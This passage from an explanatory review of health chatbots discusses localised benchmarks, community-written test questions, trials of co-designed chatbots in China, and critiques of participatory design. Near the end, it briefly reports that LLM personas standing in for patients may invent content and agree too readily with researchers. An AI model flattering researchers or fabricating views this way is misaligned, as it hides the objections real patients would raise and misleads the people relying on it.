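Some of the marks Myna Bolo lost reflect problems with the test more than with the chatbot. Asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, it correctly said that India doesn't prohibit it and suggested using a shawl for privacy, but it lost marks for not mentioning American law. It recommended rohu and katla, fish that people in India can easily buy, when the criteria required a list based on American shops. It also interpreted the message "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" as referring to 48 hours of bleeding, but in the test 48 was meant to be the woman's age.

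Other low marks may be fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier said she was crying every day and asked for medicine, perhaps herbal. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, while HealthBench's criteria called for examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reasonably reply that the chatbot should not recommend prescription drugs, but a woman in that state, wherever she lives, also needs to hear that effective treatment exists and that she should seek it soon. Two of the study's authors reviewed the marks, and members of the organisation that made Myna Bolo were also authors, so outside reviewers might have been less forgiving.

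Translating a test doesn't solve this problem. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which describes a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, notes that the right answer can depend on how patients reach a specialist and which medicines pharmacies sell without a prescription. A language model could reliably make routine substitutions, but changing the structure of a question or the value of a criterion required specialist judgement.

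### Letting communities write the test

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) started with Indian communities instead of an existing test. Their method, Samiksha, has three stages.

First, the researchers interviewed five Indian health organisations, most of which already ran chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. The researchers sorted the questions into eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and added a category for everything else.

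Next, 15 paid workers wrote 810 questions on these themes in their own languages, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers put each question to three language models, which produced 2,430 answers.

Finally, 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers. They marked "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for whether each answer was clear, helpful, complete without being too long, and apparently accurate. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded a spoken explanation of each choice.

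Many of the medical questions also involved family disagreements. One woman, whom everyone was telling to have another child, had given birth by Caesarean six years earlier and wanted a vaginal birth this time. Another writer asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A model could correctly answer an exam question about when breastfeeding should start without helping anyone deal with the relatives or the doctors.

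The human judges also caught weaknesses that AI judges missed. Developers often use one language model to grade another because it is fast and cheap, so Hamna and colleagues had two models score the same answers. Both gave nearly everything top marks, while the human judges took off marks for missing information, small factual errors and awkward language. The correlation between the AI and human scores was only about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The two models agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of about 0.40.

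Part of this gap may be noise, since people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is complete, and scores bunched at the top leave little variation to compare. The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even the older judges were somewhat useful, because they agreed with people about which of the three models was worst. Hamna and colleagues suggest using AI to sort large numbers of answers and having people check the important ones.

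### What a community test costs

Writing the 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or less than $100, at 10 rupees a question. Judging tasks paid 20 rupees each, and the five organisations gave their time without charge. Most of the effort went into training and supervision. The workers were used to transcribing and translating, and at first they found it hard to invent questions. Coordinators had to coach them individually and send back questions that sounded like a textbook.

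The examples that helped people get started also influenced what they wrote. After seeing a sample question about snakebites, several people asked about rat bites, much as designers in the fixation experiments copied the pictures they had seen. The invented questions were also often less urgent than real ones. The researchers tried to include 260 real questions from a chatbot's records, translated into each language, but left them out of the scoring because many made no sense without the rest of the conversation.

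The judges were least sure about accuracy, even though the researchers had asked only for their general impression. This is a serious limit in health, where a clear, friendly answer can be wrong. Patients can judge whether they understand an answer and could act on it, but a clinician has to check whether it is true. The neighbourhood clinic could run both checks on a small scale by asking ten patients to write five questions each and having a nurse and a patient mark every answer separately.

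The method has since grown beyond the pilot. Microsoft reports more than 20,000 items in 11 languages and 100,000 human evaluations. Karya, which recruited the workers, says the questions now cover several subjects.

A test based on community input can still leave out part of what people said. The health organisations had stressed that a good chatbot should start by asking for missing details, because people's first messages often leave them out. But the pilot scored a single answer to a single question, and none of its four criteria rewarded asking for more. If a woman wrote only that her baby had a fever, a model that replied "How old is your baby?" could get a "no" for completeness, even though a nurse would ask that first.

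## Does co-design make a health chatbot better?

Researchers often treat the benefits of co-design as settled. *Behavior Emotion Therapy System and You* (2025), a paper about a chatbot for anxiety, states that co-design "ensures better design, overall outcome, and sustainability". Such a claim may mean only that a co-designed chatbot can help people, which researchers can test by comparing it with no chatbot. It may mean that co-designed chatbots help more than others do, which requires comparing the two kinds. Or it may mean that co-design is the reason they help more. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps factors such as funding and engineering skill equal, because they could also explain why co-designed chatbots do better.

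Randomised trials show that a co-designed chatbot can help, but there is very little evidence on whether co-design made it better. Some findings from other health software are discouraging.

### What the trial of P&P Care tested

Li and colleagues tested P&P Care, their Chinese primary-care chatbot, in March 2025. Local members of the co-design team recruited residents of 11 provinces who needed a health consultation or were willing to try one with an LLM. The researchers randomly assigned 2,202 people to two groups. Everyone recalled their recent illnesses and then consulted the chatbot, but only one group first received the short video lessons on how to talk to it. After 58 people opted out and 31 dropped out because of network problems, 2,113 remained, 59% of them in rural areas.

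The main outcome was how well patients recognised their own health needs, which a panel judged from the conversations on a five-point scale. People who had the lessons averaged 2.95 (standard deviation 1.22), and people who didn't averaged 2.34 (standard deviation 1.02). Dividing the difference of 0.61 by the typical spread of individual scores, about 1.12, gives a standardised difference of about 0.54, which researchers usually call a medium effect. If the scores followed bell curves, the average person with the lessons would score higher than about 70% of those without them, but a random person without the lessons would still outscore a random person with them about a third of the time.

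Both groups used the same co-designed chatbot, so the trial is evidence for the lessons and can't show whether the workshops improved the chatbot. The lessons came out of the workshops, but doctors and engineers working alone might also have thought of a video about starting a conversation. Nobody compared the co-designed lessons with lessons professionals wrote by themselves.

### What the panel could see

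The assessors didn't know who had received the lessons, which is a strength. But they were the same panel that had helped develop the chatbot, and only one of them scored each conversation. The lessons also taught people how to behave in a conversation, which is what the panel scored. Someone who has learned to describe their main problem clearly will look more aware in a transcript, even if they don't understand their illness any better.

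Patients rated their own awareness almost the same in both groups, at 3.79 with the lessons and 3.72 without. Li and colleagues report that the lessons narrowed the gap between these ratings and the panel's scores, which could matter because overconfident people may delay seeking care. However, nearly all of the narrowing came from the panel's higher scores, so this finding mostly repeats the main result. The trial did not follow patients afterwards to see whether they got treatment or felt better.

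The lessons had looked twice as effective on simulated patients, raising awareness by 1.25 points. The researchers suspected that real people would improve less. They checked the results after enrolling 500 participants and raised their target from 1,200 to 2,000.

People aged 40 and over gained more from the lessons than younger people did. Their awareness was 0.76 points higher with the lessons, compared with 0.38 points for younger people. This fits the workshops, where older people in particular had asked for help starting a conversation.

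The gain was 0.53 points in rural areas and 0.73 in cities. Li and colleagues suspect that rural participants engaged less with the lessons, but they couldn't monitor whether anyone watched them. The chatbot's trouble with some dialects may also have contributed. Bad connections probably weren't the main reason, since fewer than 2% of people in either setting dropped out because of network problems. Li and colleagues also write that the lessons brought rural and urban scores closer together. Since city residents gained more, that would mean rural participants scored higher without the lessons, so they may have needed them less. Judging by the standard errors, the difference in gains could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.4 points.

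### Why no group received ordinary care

A trial usually compares a new treatment with the care patients would otherwise get. Li and colleagues couldn't do this because primary care doctors were extremely scarce, and those they approached were reluctant to record their routine work, citing privacy and workload. The researchers instead collected 110 recorded consultations from clinics and 110 from a telemedicine platform, then had doctors rate them alongside the chatbot's conversations. With the lessons, P&P Care scored 4.13 out of 5 for diagnosis, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine.

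This comparison is much weaker than the randomised one because the two sets contained different patients with different problems. It also favours the chatbot, which works only in words. In 39% of the clinic consultations, the clinician examined the patient, for example by listening to the chest or measuring blood pressure, which a transcript can't fully capture. On the other hand, doctors who agree to be recorded may be better than average, which would make the chatbot look worse than it should.

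A related trial did include a group without a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a report for the doctor. Patients, caregivers, community health workers, nurses and doctors helped refine it. The trial covered 2,069 patients at two busy hospitals in western China. Some used PreA on their own, some used it with help from staff, and the rest went straight to the specialist.

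Appointments averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Despite the shorter appointments, patients who had used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 out of 5, against 3.44) and thought the doctor more attentive. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings. Specialists also rated PreA's reports far higher for coordinating care than the comparison group's reports, but those gave only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have been an improvement.

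This is good evidence that a co-designed chatbot can be useful in a crowded hospital. It doesn't show that co-design was necessary, because a chatbot designed by the specialists alone might have saved as much time.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is more effective than passively collecting local data. They base this on an experiment with 300 simulated patients that compared PreA with a version trained further on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. Experts gave PreA 4.67 out of 5 for diagnosis and the retrained version 2.47. The retrained version offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed, and it picked up an unfriendly tone from the clinicians.

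The result is a useful warning to any clinic that plans to train a chatbot on its own recordings. The consultations were rushed, averaging about one and a half to four minutes depending on the province, and training on them made the model's consultations rushed too. Both versions started from the same co-designed chatbot, and the extra training took priority over the co-designed instructions whenever they conflicted. The experiment shows that training on bad examples can make a good chatbot worse, but it doesn't show what co-design contributed. For that, the researchers would have needed to include a version that professionals had designed without the community.

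### Why did users like the diagnoses?

In the P&P Care trial, 1,724 people found the chatbot more useful than their usual primary care. About 68% valued its preliminary diagnoses, more than valued any other feature. This seems to conflict with the Latin American workshops, where some participants were adamant that a chatbot should not diagnose.

A shortage of doctors is one possible reason. Li and colleagues report that China has 2.77 general practitioners per 10,000 people, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. A tentative diagnosis is more useful to someone who can't easily get a firm one. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, though, because participants in Peru and Argentina also complained about shortages of doctors and appointments.

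The two groups were also answering different questions. People in the workshops were discussing what chatbots in general should be allowed to do, and may have been imagining the worst cases. People in the trial had just received an answer about their own symptoms. They had also agreed to try an LLM consultation, so the people most opposed to one probably didn't take part. The 68% is a share of only those participants who preferred the chatbot to their usual care. It comes to about 56% of all participants.

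The word "diagnosis" may also mean different things. P&P Care offered possible diagnoses rather than a definite one, and the researchers had told people not to act on its advice without consulting a clinician. PreA's suggestions went to a specialist who saw the patient shortly afterwards. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 valued its preliminary diagnoses. The professional in Córdoba who said that diagnosis is "what the doctor is for" might well accept a chatbot that passes its suggestions to a doctor.

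None of this shows that the workshop participants were wrong. A patient can be grateful for a diagnosis that turns out to be mistaken, and a ban on diagnosis is meant to prevent rare disasters that would not show up in a satisfaction survey. The neighbourhood clinic could ask patients what they think of the chatbot's suggestions straight after they use it, and again once a doctor has examined them.

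### Co-designed programmes that made no difference

Co-design doesn't guarantee that a product will work. *A co-designed mHealth programme to support healthy lifestyles* (Ni Mhurchu, Te Morenga and colleagues, 2019) tested an app that Māori and Pasifika communities in New Zealand had helped create from the beginning. It included Māori proverbs and local recipes, and Pasifika users who met their goals could grow a virtual coconut tree. The communities also helped design the trial, which enrolled 1,451 adults through churches, sports clubs and other groups. Half the groups got the app, and the other half got a version that only asked questions.

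After 12 weeks, 57% of people in both arms were following at least three of four guidelines on exercise, smoking, alcohol, and fruit and vegetables. Only 26% of those with the full app had set any goals. Ni Mhurchu and colleagues conclude that apps aimed at individual behaviour have small effects, and that improving a population's health also requires structural changes. Still, a conventionally designed app might have done just as badly, or attracted even fewer users.

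*Digital health interventions* reports similarly disappointing results from a trial of a co-designed web app with 934 people who had or were at risk of heart disease. The app did not significantly increase the proportion taking the recommended medicines, although physical activity improved. People were mostly positive about the app in interviews, so it would have looked like a clear success if the researchers had relied on those alone.

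Less rigorous studies tend to report more encouraging results. *The processes and impacts of co-designed health interventions* (2025), a review of programmes for Pacific populations, reports benefits in 19 of 21 studies. But seven of the 11 studies that measured health directly did not randomly assign participants to groups, so other changes in participants' lives could explain some of the improvement. Two randomised trials in the review, one on blood pressure and one on blood sugar, also found benefits.

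### Do players design better health games?

The most direct attempt to compare design methods concerns games. *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games* (DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) combined randomised trials of 58 games that promote healthy habits and sorted the games by how much the intended players had contributed to the design. The effects below are standardised differences, like the 0.54 for the Chinese lessons.

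| Players' role | Effect on behaviour | Effect on confidence in changing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 (4 studies) | 0.38 (8 studies) |
| Tested a finished version | 0.52 (4 studies) | 0.31 (3 studies) |
| Gave ideas early or co-designed | 0.08 (14 studies) | 0.17 (9 studies) |

Games that players helped make changed behaviour less than games that players had only tested. They also did less for players' confidence than games designed without players. The figure of 0.54 for behaviour is very unreliable, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 1.31.

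These results don't prove that participation does harm, because nobody randomly assigned the design methods. Perhaps teams chose participation when they faced a harder problem or a group that earlier programmes had failed to reach. DeSmet and colleagues also couldn't tell whether designers had used the players' ideas.

The effects may have depended on which part of the game players helped design. Games in which they co-designed the challenge had larger effects on outcomes such as knowledge and attitudes, while games in which they co-designed the characters had smaller effects on behaviour. The researchers made many such comparisons on few studies, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense, because a workshop that spends most of its time on a chatbot's appearance may have little time left to discuss what the chatbot should ask patients.

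Evidence from health services in general is no more conclusive. Cochrane's *When healthcare consumers (patients, carers and family members) and healthcare providers work together* (2021) reviews trials in which patients and staff met regularly to make decisions about services. The reviewers found only five trials, with 16,257 service users, and could not tell whether the partnerships had any effect. None of the trials measured whether the changes reflected users' priorities, surely the first thing a partnership should achieve.

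### What did the patients do?

Comparing co-designed chatbots with others requires knowing which ones were co-designed. *Examining Patient Engagement in Chatbot Development Approaches* (Sadasivan, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 studies of chatbots for healthy eating, exercise and mental wellness. Eight reported involving patients, but only three described that involvement well enough to assess.

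The reviewers used a checklist that gives one point each for reporting the aim of involving patients, the methods, the results, the influence on the product, and what went well or badly. The report on the exercise chatbot for English- and Spanish-speaking women scored three out of five, and the other two reports scored one. A low score means only that the report was incomplete, and the patients may have done a great deal that it left out.

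Newer reviews, which cover digital health more broadly, suggest that the problem persists. *An umbrella review on how digital health intervention co-design is conducted* (2024) covers 21 earlier reviews, all of critically low quality. Fewer than half of them reported how often and how widely participants were involved. In *Patient engagement strategies in digital health interventions for cancer survivors* (2025), only two studies met every item on the checklist that Sadasivan and colleagues had used.

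*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (2026) describes German chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases. Two patients helped choose the source documents and refine the instructions, and their suggestions led to more empathetic language and a simpler disclaimer. The paper also reports that the patients were unpaid and that there were no documented criteria for choosing them.

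*Evaluation of a Clinical Protocol–Guided Chatbot to Support Telecarers in Diabetes Management* also describes its chatbot as co-designed, but the designers it lists are clinicians, telecarers, developers, engineers, content designers and researchers. Patients contributed through transcripts of their past calls. A review that grouped chatbots by whether they were called co-designed would put this one with the German ones.

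Reporting may improve, because *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, now asks researchers to describe how they involved patients and the public or explain why they didn't. Better reports would make comparisons fairer but still couldn't show that co-design caused a difference.

### An experiment that would test co-design

The neighbourhood clinic could help run a proper test. Two teams would get the same language model, budget, deadline and minimum safety rules. One team, made up of clinicians and designers, would interview patients and have them try prototypes. The other would design with patients from the start. Each team would write a specification, and developers who didn't know which team wrote which would build both chatbots.

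The clinic would then randomly assign new patients to one chatbot or the other without telling them how it was designed. Assessors who also hadn't been told would check whether the advice was safe, whether patients understood it and whether they got the care they needed. The researchers would have to choose these outcomes in advance, with both teams' agreement, because the co-design team alone might choose outcomes that favoured its own chatbot.

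Equal budgets are important because involving patients takes extra time. If the co-design team got more money, the experiment would partly test the effect of the extra money. With equal budgets, the other team could spend the workshop money on more testing. A real clinic faces the same choice between workshops and more testing.

One clinic would not be enough, however many patients it had, because two teams using the same method can produce very different chatbots. Comparing one team per method would mostly show which team was better. Suppose that individual patients' scores have a standard deviation of 1, and that the average scores of chatbots designed by the same method vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. With *k* teams per method and *n* patients per team, the standard error of the difference between the methods is √(2 × (0.3²/*k* + 1/(*k* × *n*))). With one team per method and 1,000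 patients per team, the standard error is 0.43. With ten teams per method and 100 patients per team, it is 0.14, although both designs have 2,000 patients in total. The design with ten teams per method could reliably detect an effect as big as that of the Chinese lessons, but could easily miss one of 0.2.

DeSmet and colleagues mention a more basic objection, that researchers may not discover what they should have kept equal until participation is under way. For example, patients might ask for a booking-system link that the other team never considered. The experiment could treat this as part of the effect of co-design if both teams had been free to ask for the link. It would then test the whole process but not show which part helped.

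The experiment also requires both teams to build a chatbot, so it could not count it as a success if patients decided that the clinic needs a second receptionist instead. Such a decision may be the most valuable result of talking about health first. A further experiment could give some clinics a chatbot and let workshops at other clinics decide how to spend the same money.

### Participation as something owed to people

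Some advocates of participatory design would support it whatever such experiments show about average outcomes, because they think people should have a say in systems that affect their lives. DeSmet and colleagues say this view treats participation as a moral imperative because it gives communities more control over their lives. The Scandinavian trade unions had similar reasons. *Critical conversations* (2025) applies the idea to medical AI, arguing that since doctors now share decisions with patients, developers should make patients active participants too.

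A surgeon asks for a patient's consent because it is the patient's body, and would still have to ask if a trial showed that consent had no effect on recovery. If communities are owed a say in a chatbot's design in the same way, a trial showing that co-design did not improve the chatbot is no reason to abandon co-design.

The comparison is limited because a patient who consents to surgery decides about herself, while twelve people in a workshop help decide what thousands of others will get. Those others may never have heard of the workshop, but they still need safe advice from the chatbot. A community could reasonably accept a slightly less effective chatbot in exchange for more control over it, but the community's participation would not excuse a chatbot that told a woman with pre-eclampsia to rest at home.

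If the point of co-design is also to give people control, many workshops fall short. An afternoon workshop doesn't give participants control if the designers are free to ignore them, even if the chatbot improves. Evidence about outcomes still matters to participants. A patient might gladly give up a day's work to have a say, or she might do so only because she expects better care for her neighbours. The clinic should tell her that nobody yet knows whether her time will make the chatbot better.

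## Who takes part, and who decides?

If people are owed a say in a health chatbot, it matters who gets that say and how much they can change. Some of the sharpest critics of co-design run workshops themselves. They object to the format, how organisers choose participants, and how little those participants decide. Recently, researchers have begun to worry that AI will replace participants.

### Crayons and old grievances

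Harrington and colleagues call the design workshop an "affluent and privileged activity". They draw on two series of workshops in Chicago, including one on health with older African Americans. The 13 participants in the health series were aged 65 to 79, belonged to a residential centre for older people and had incomes below $20,000 a year. Over five weeks, they made collages, photographed their surroundings, brainstormed and built paper prototypes.

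The researchers and a member of the centre's staff had planned craft activities because residents already did crafts there for fun. The collages went well, but residents found it belittling to brainstorm with markers and coloured pencils. One compared the exercise to "little kids coloring in coloring books". People who enjoy crafts as a hobby may not want to use them to discuss problems such as mould in their carpets.

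Brainstorming also caused trouble. Designers often ask for "blue-sky" ideas, which ignore cost and feasibility. These residents couldn't ignore cost, because lack of money was much of their problem. One of their designs was a petition to the housing authority. Harrington and colleagues call blue-sky thinking a luxury. It seems to have worked better with the families who invented magical tools for kidney care, perhaps because they already had a medical team trying to help them.

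Residents held back too, because they feared that complaining about their building could cost them their lease. At first they also saw the researchers as allies of the management. Some distrusted Northwestern University, which ran the workshops. One remembered when it "would use us for studies but we couldn't get medical help". Others said that researchers collected their data and never contacted them again.

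The second series had two workshops on city technology, with 55 participants. One woman said she was uneasy because for the university "it's a research project". Some people can be heard on the recordings telling the person next to them more than they told the whole table. Of the 37 people who filled in a questionnaire, 34 had some college education, and the average household income was between $60,000 and $69,000. So poverty and lack of schooling can't fully explain why the activities felt foreign.

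This evidence comes from researchers reflecting on their own workshops, which they didn't compare with any other format. Some of it is positive, as the older residents said they felt more able to look after their health and change their neighbourhood. Better pens would resolve some of the complaints. For the rest, Harrington and colleagues recommend learning how institutions have treated local people, letting participants choose how much to tell, and taking seriously ideas that don't involve technology. They also recommend paying residents as co-designers and staying in the community after the funding ends.

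Staying involved with a community takes researchers time and work beyond the workshops. Members of the team spent several months volunteering at the centre before the health workshops began. In the second series, participants asked the lead researcher for campus tours, talks at a church and help at a food pantry. Universities mostly reward publications, and Harrington and colleagues think researchers will keep abandoning communities until that changes.

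The neighbourhood clinic has an advantage here because it will still be there next year. But its patients depend on it, much as the residents depended on their landlord, and may not want to criticise the receptionists while at the clinic. A residents' association could host the workshop and pass on complaints anonymously.

### Who gets an invitation

Workshops tend to reach people who have a free day, speak the language used and know someone who knows the organisers. Peters and colleagues admit that their study included only Spanish speakers who could get to the venue. They also say that recruitment affected who was in each group. In Huancayo, for example, the "professionals" included medical students.

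They reply that no study can represent a continent, and that even global surveys reach only the people who answer them. Comparing very different places can still reveal recurring patterns. This is a good defence of workshops as a way to find problems, since one woman in Lima was enough to reveal that clinics may turn away older people who come alone. The defence is poor when a workshop has to settle a conflict, such as whether relatives may see a patient's messages. If daughters-in-law can't attend, the decision will probably favour their mothers-in-law.

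Leaders of AI projects usually choose the participants themselves. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 projects and found that project leaders chose the participants in 74 of them. Only six projects relied on relationships with community groups to help choose. One researcher admitted that the team started with people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to help.

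Even projects that look inclusive may involve the people who would use a system to make decisions but leave out the people those decisions are about. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of how AI projects recruit, lists 24 papers that involved the first group but only 14 that involved the second. At the clinic, this would mean consulting the nurses who read the chatbot's summaries but not the patients the summaries describe.

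A workshop can also exclude people after they arrive. Villari and Scupelli (2026) make this point in *Reframing Participation*, which introduces ten papers from a design conference. The mothers in Peru who had to feed a baby during the discussion could not fully take part.

Other methods can help people take part. In one of the ten projects, researchers in Brussels worked with people who could no longer speak, including some with late-stage dementia. They gave one resident plastic rings to handle and learned that the resident had a habit of counting. In rural Utah, an LGBTQ+ group agreed that members could take part through written chat, emojis or silence. Researchers couldn't use plastic rings to learn how a chatbot should explain a blood test, but a patient who can't spare a day or speak in front of strangers could easily send the clinic a voice message.

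### What participants get to decide

Delgado and colleagues wanted to know how much power participants have in AI projects that call themselves participatory. They compared nine traditions of participation, from Scandinavian participatory design to the theory of voting, and drew from them four questions to ask of any project: why it involves people, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and what form their participation takes. The answers range from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the process.

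The researchers then applied these questions to the 80 projects, which they found in papers from computing conferences, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. They found mostly consultation:

| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The user interface | 80 |
| The AI model, such as its type, inputs or thresholds | 8 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
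| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

Contact with participants was also brief. Researchers in 68 of the 80 projects asked people about their preferences or values, in interviews, surveys or role play, for example, but 57 of those projects asked only once. Just three of the 80 involved community members from beginning to end.

The zero in the table may partly reflect how the projects were selected. Delgado and colleagues point out that the sample included only AI projects, and a community that decided against AI would be unlikely to appear in a paper about designing it. The figures also cover AI research in general up to 2023, not just health chatbots. But they are consistent with many of the health workshops, where participants could change what a tool did but not decide whether it was built.

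The interviewees said they would have liked to share more power but were held back by company targets, short grants and the pressure to publish. One said that in practice "participatory" often meant two hours, which was "better than nothing". Another thought it would be wrong to ask people to vote a hundred times a day. That is a fair objection to having participants in every meeting, since a patient with a job and two children may be glad to leave the choice of database to someone else.

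Delgado and colleagues don't insist that a community should own every project, but they reject the idea that any participation is better than none. A workshop can take up people's time without benefiting them, give more influence to those who already speak for the community, or use up the goodwill that a more serious attempt would need. They recommend that each project specify how much authority participants will have. The clinic could do this on one page of the invitation: "We have already decided to buy a chatbot. You will decide which calls it handles. We want your advice on its tone."

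*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a later survey, collected 131 participatory AI projects from around the world. It classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultations. Mushkani left out projects in which people merely tested a product or had no documented way to influence decisions. These criteria would have excluded many of the projects in the earlier sample, so the more encouraging results don't mean that power has shifted since 2023.

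Both surveys found that participants rarely help build the model itself. In Mushkani's survey, they helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in nine. The collection also leans towards rich countries. Half of the projects are in North America or Europe and seven are in Latin America, partly because the searches were mainly in English and German. The searches would also miss a chatbot run by a neighbourhood group in Huancayo if the group had no website.

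### Participation washing

Some researchers in the field accuse organisations of "participation washing". *ONION* (2025), a paper on designing databases with the people they affect, explains the term as superficial participation that serves to satisfy the law or improve public relations. Mona Sloane and colleagues, cited by Delgado and colleagues, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who labels data for an AI company participates only in the first sense, by contributing labour to its product.

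*The urban right to AI* (2026) warns that organisations can pick the community input they like and keep control of the agenda and the product. Suppose a clinic's patients ask for a way to reach a nurse, a ban on selling data and a friendlier greeting. The clinic changes only the greeting and puts up a poster saying "Designed with our patients". The claim is true, but it makes the chatbot harder to criticise, because anyone who complains seems to be arguing with the patients.

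*The Right to AI* (2025) concludes from nine participatory projects that late consultation often feels like a token gesture because the basic decisions have already been made. A health service that invites residents a month before its chatbot launches can probably change little except the chatbot's wording.

Demanding more participation everywhere can also do harm. Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*, reviewed 47 papers and traced many of the tensions in them to researchers' power over their community partners. But they also warn that requiring every paper to have an author from the community could force someone to reveal that they belong to a stigmatised group. Similarly, patients who designed a chatbot about HIV might strongly object to being photographed.

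A workshop is participation-washing when the organisation claims to have shared more power over decisions than it did. A clinic that asks only for help with wording, says so, and then uses the help has not misled anyone. An outsider can check by asking which decisions participants changed, and especially whether they changed any that the organisation would have preferred to keep.

### A risk calculator that patients redesigned

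Patients can influence much more than a tool's wording if organisers prepare them and leave its purpose open. *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 11 people with heart failure helped a European project design an AI tool that predicts cardiovascular risk. The tool, which is not a chatbot, could help doctors decide whether someone in an emergency department can safely go home.

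The patients first took an online course and attended a webinar about AI. They then met for five sessions of design activities over two days. At the start, they reacted to what others had made, as they were used to doing. Later they worked in two separate groups, and both turned the doctor's tool into one for patients.

Both groups wanted the tool to consider the whole person as well as test results. They also wanted it to describe the risk in words, with clear next steps, instead of giving a number. Patients would choose how much explanation to see. Because the prediction concerned their own risk of dying, they also designed emotional safeguards. They wanted the tool to show no prediction when it couldn't make a reliable one.

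That last request would affect how the tool works internally. A risk model can produce a number for almost anyone, including a patient unlike those in its training data. To make it withhold unreliable predictions, developers have to estimate how reliable each prediction is and choose a cut-off. A strict cut-off prevents more bad predictions but leaves more people without any prediction. These may often be people with unusual conditions or from groups that are rare in the data. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore decides who gets no answer. A clinic's chatbot could follow the same principle by saying that it can't judge a symptom and that a nurse will call, if a nurse is available.

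The workshop is good evidence that patients can comment on more than colours and buttons. Some of the AI researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed worried that people without technical knowledge couldn't discuss design choices, but a course and a webinar apparently did much to prepare the participants here. The similarity between the two groups' designs is less surprising, though, because both groups had the same preparation and did activities based on the same guideline for trustworthy AI. The format also suited people who were well enough to attend for two days, which many people with heart failure are not.

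Patients can also change a design without controlling the product. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues say that the patients' designs will feed into the project. The patients said that one workshop was not enough, and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished tool. If a hospital later prefers a number on a doctor's screen, patients can't stop it just because they drew something else in a workshop.

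### When someone else plays the patient

Organisers who can't find or afford participants sometimes use substitutes. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers spoke for children and actors played patients. One technology company asked employees to represent people from similar backgrounds. In other projects, designers met the participants and reported to the engineers, and one AI researcher recalled, "I hardly got to talk to them at all".

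Some projects used a model as a substitute for participants. Participants made a series of choices between two options, and the model learned the pattern and then voted on their behalf. This is attractive when a service has to make hundreds of small decisions a day. But people's views can change while they are answering. In one project on sharing out resources, a participant might start by favouring places nearby, then begin to consider poverty and other people's needs. A model trained on the first few answers would keep voting according to a view the person had abandoned.

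Large language models make it much easier to substitute for real participants. A researcher can write ten persona prompts, such as "You are a 68-year-old widow with diabetes who distrusts hospitals", and get ten opinions of a new chatbot within a minute, with no meals or travel to pay for. Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, warn that such personas and virtual patient panels can distort patients' voices or remove them from research altogether.

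They warn that the model may make things up, sound too confident, agree too readily with the researcher, or repeat sexist and racist ideas. Ready agreement is especially dangerous here because the point of asking patients is to hear objections. If one model wrote all ten personas, their opinions are also not independent, and the AI agents in the British study of home energy tended to answer alike.

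Lammons and colleagues also worry about what researchers would fail to learn without patients. They cite the view that learning is the most important result of involving patients. A designer who hears an older woman describe how a clinic sent her away may remember it for years and ask about it in the next project. A model might happen to generate the same story for a persona, but the designer would have no reason to believe it.

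AI has sensible uses in this work. Lammons and colleagues acknowledge that it can save time for overstretched staff and make participation more accessible, for instance by putting a technical document into plain language before a meeting. They provide a checklist for using it without displacing patients. Simulated patients are also useful for testing software, as the Chinese team did with P&P Care, because they can supply the many plausible messages a test needs, and any faults they expose are real. But they can't give a clinic consent to do anything, because they have nothing to lose if the chatbot fails.

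### What a community can keep

Participants usually leave a workshop with their pay and perhaps a summary, but they could keep more than that. The Latin American participants were paid the minimum wage, whereas Harrington and colleagues want residents to earn as much as other co-designers, or to receive help in exchange for their time. Higher pay recognises participants' expertise but gives them no authority, and someone who relies on the fee may be slower to object. Money can also go to the community. After the Chicago workshops on city technology, the lead researcher pushed for an annual grant for small, community-led organisations working on local technology problems, and later joined its committee.

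Communities can also keep rights over their data. Mushkani describes Indigenous language projects in which the community decides who may use its recordings and for what. Patients at the neighbourhood clinic could let the clinic use their stories and test questions to improve its own chatbot, but forbid the software firm to sell them or train other products on them. They would need to agree on these terms before sharing anything, because it is very hard to remove a story from a model trained on it.

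Monitoring matters because a chatbot can change after everyone has approved it, for example when the company behind its language model releases a new version. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers that describe the algorithms the city uses and let residents send feedback. A clinic could do more by paying a few patients to read a sample of conversations each month, with the users' permission. Whenever the model changed, these patients could also rerun the test questions that residents wrote and compare the answers. A city can still ignore the feedback it receives, as can a clinic that hasn't promised to respond to its monitors.

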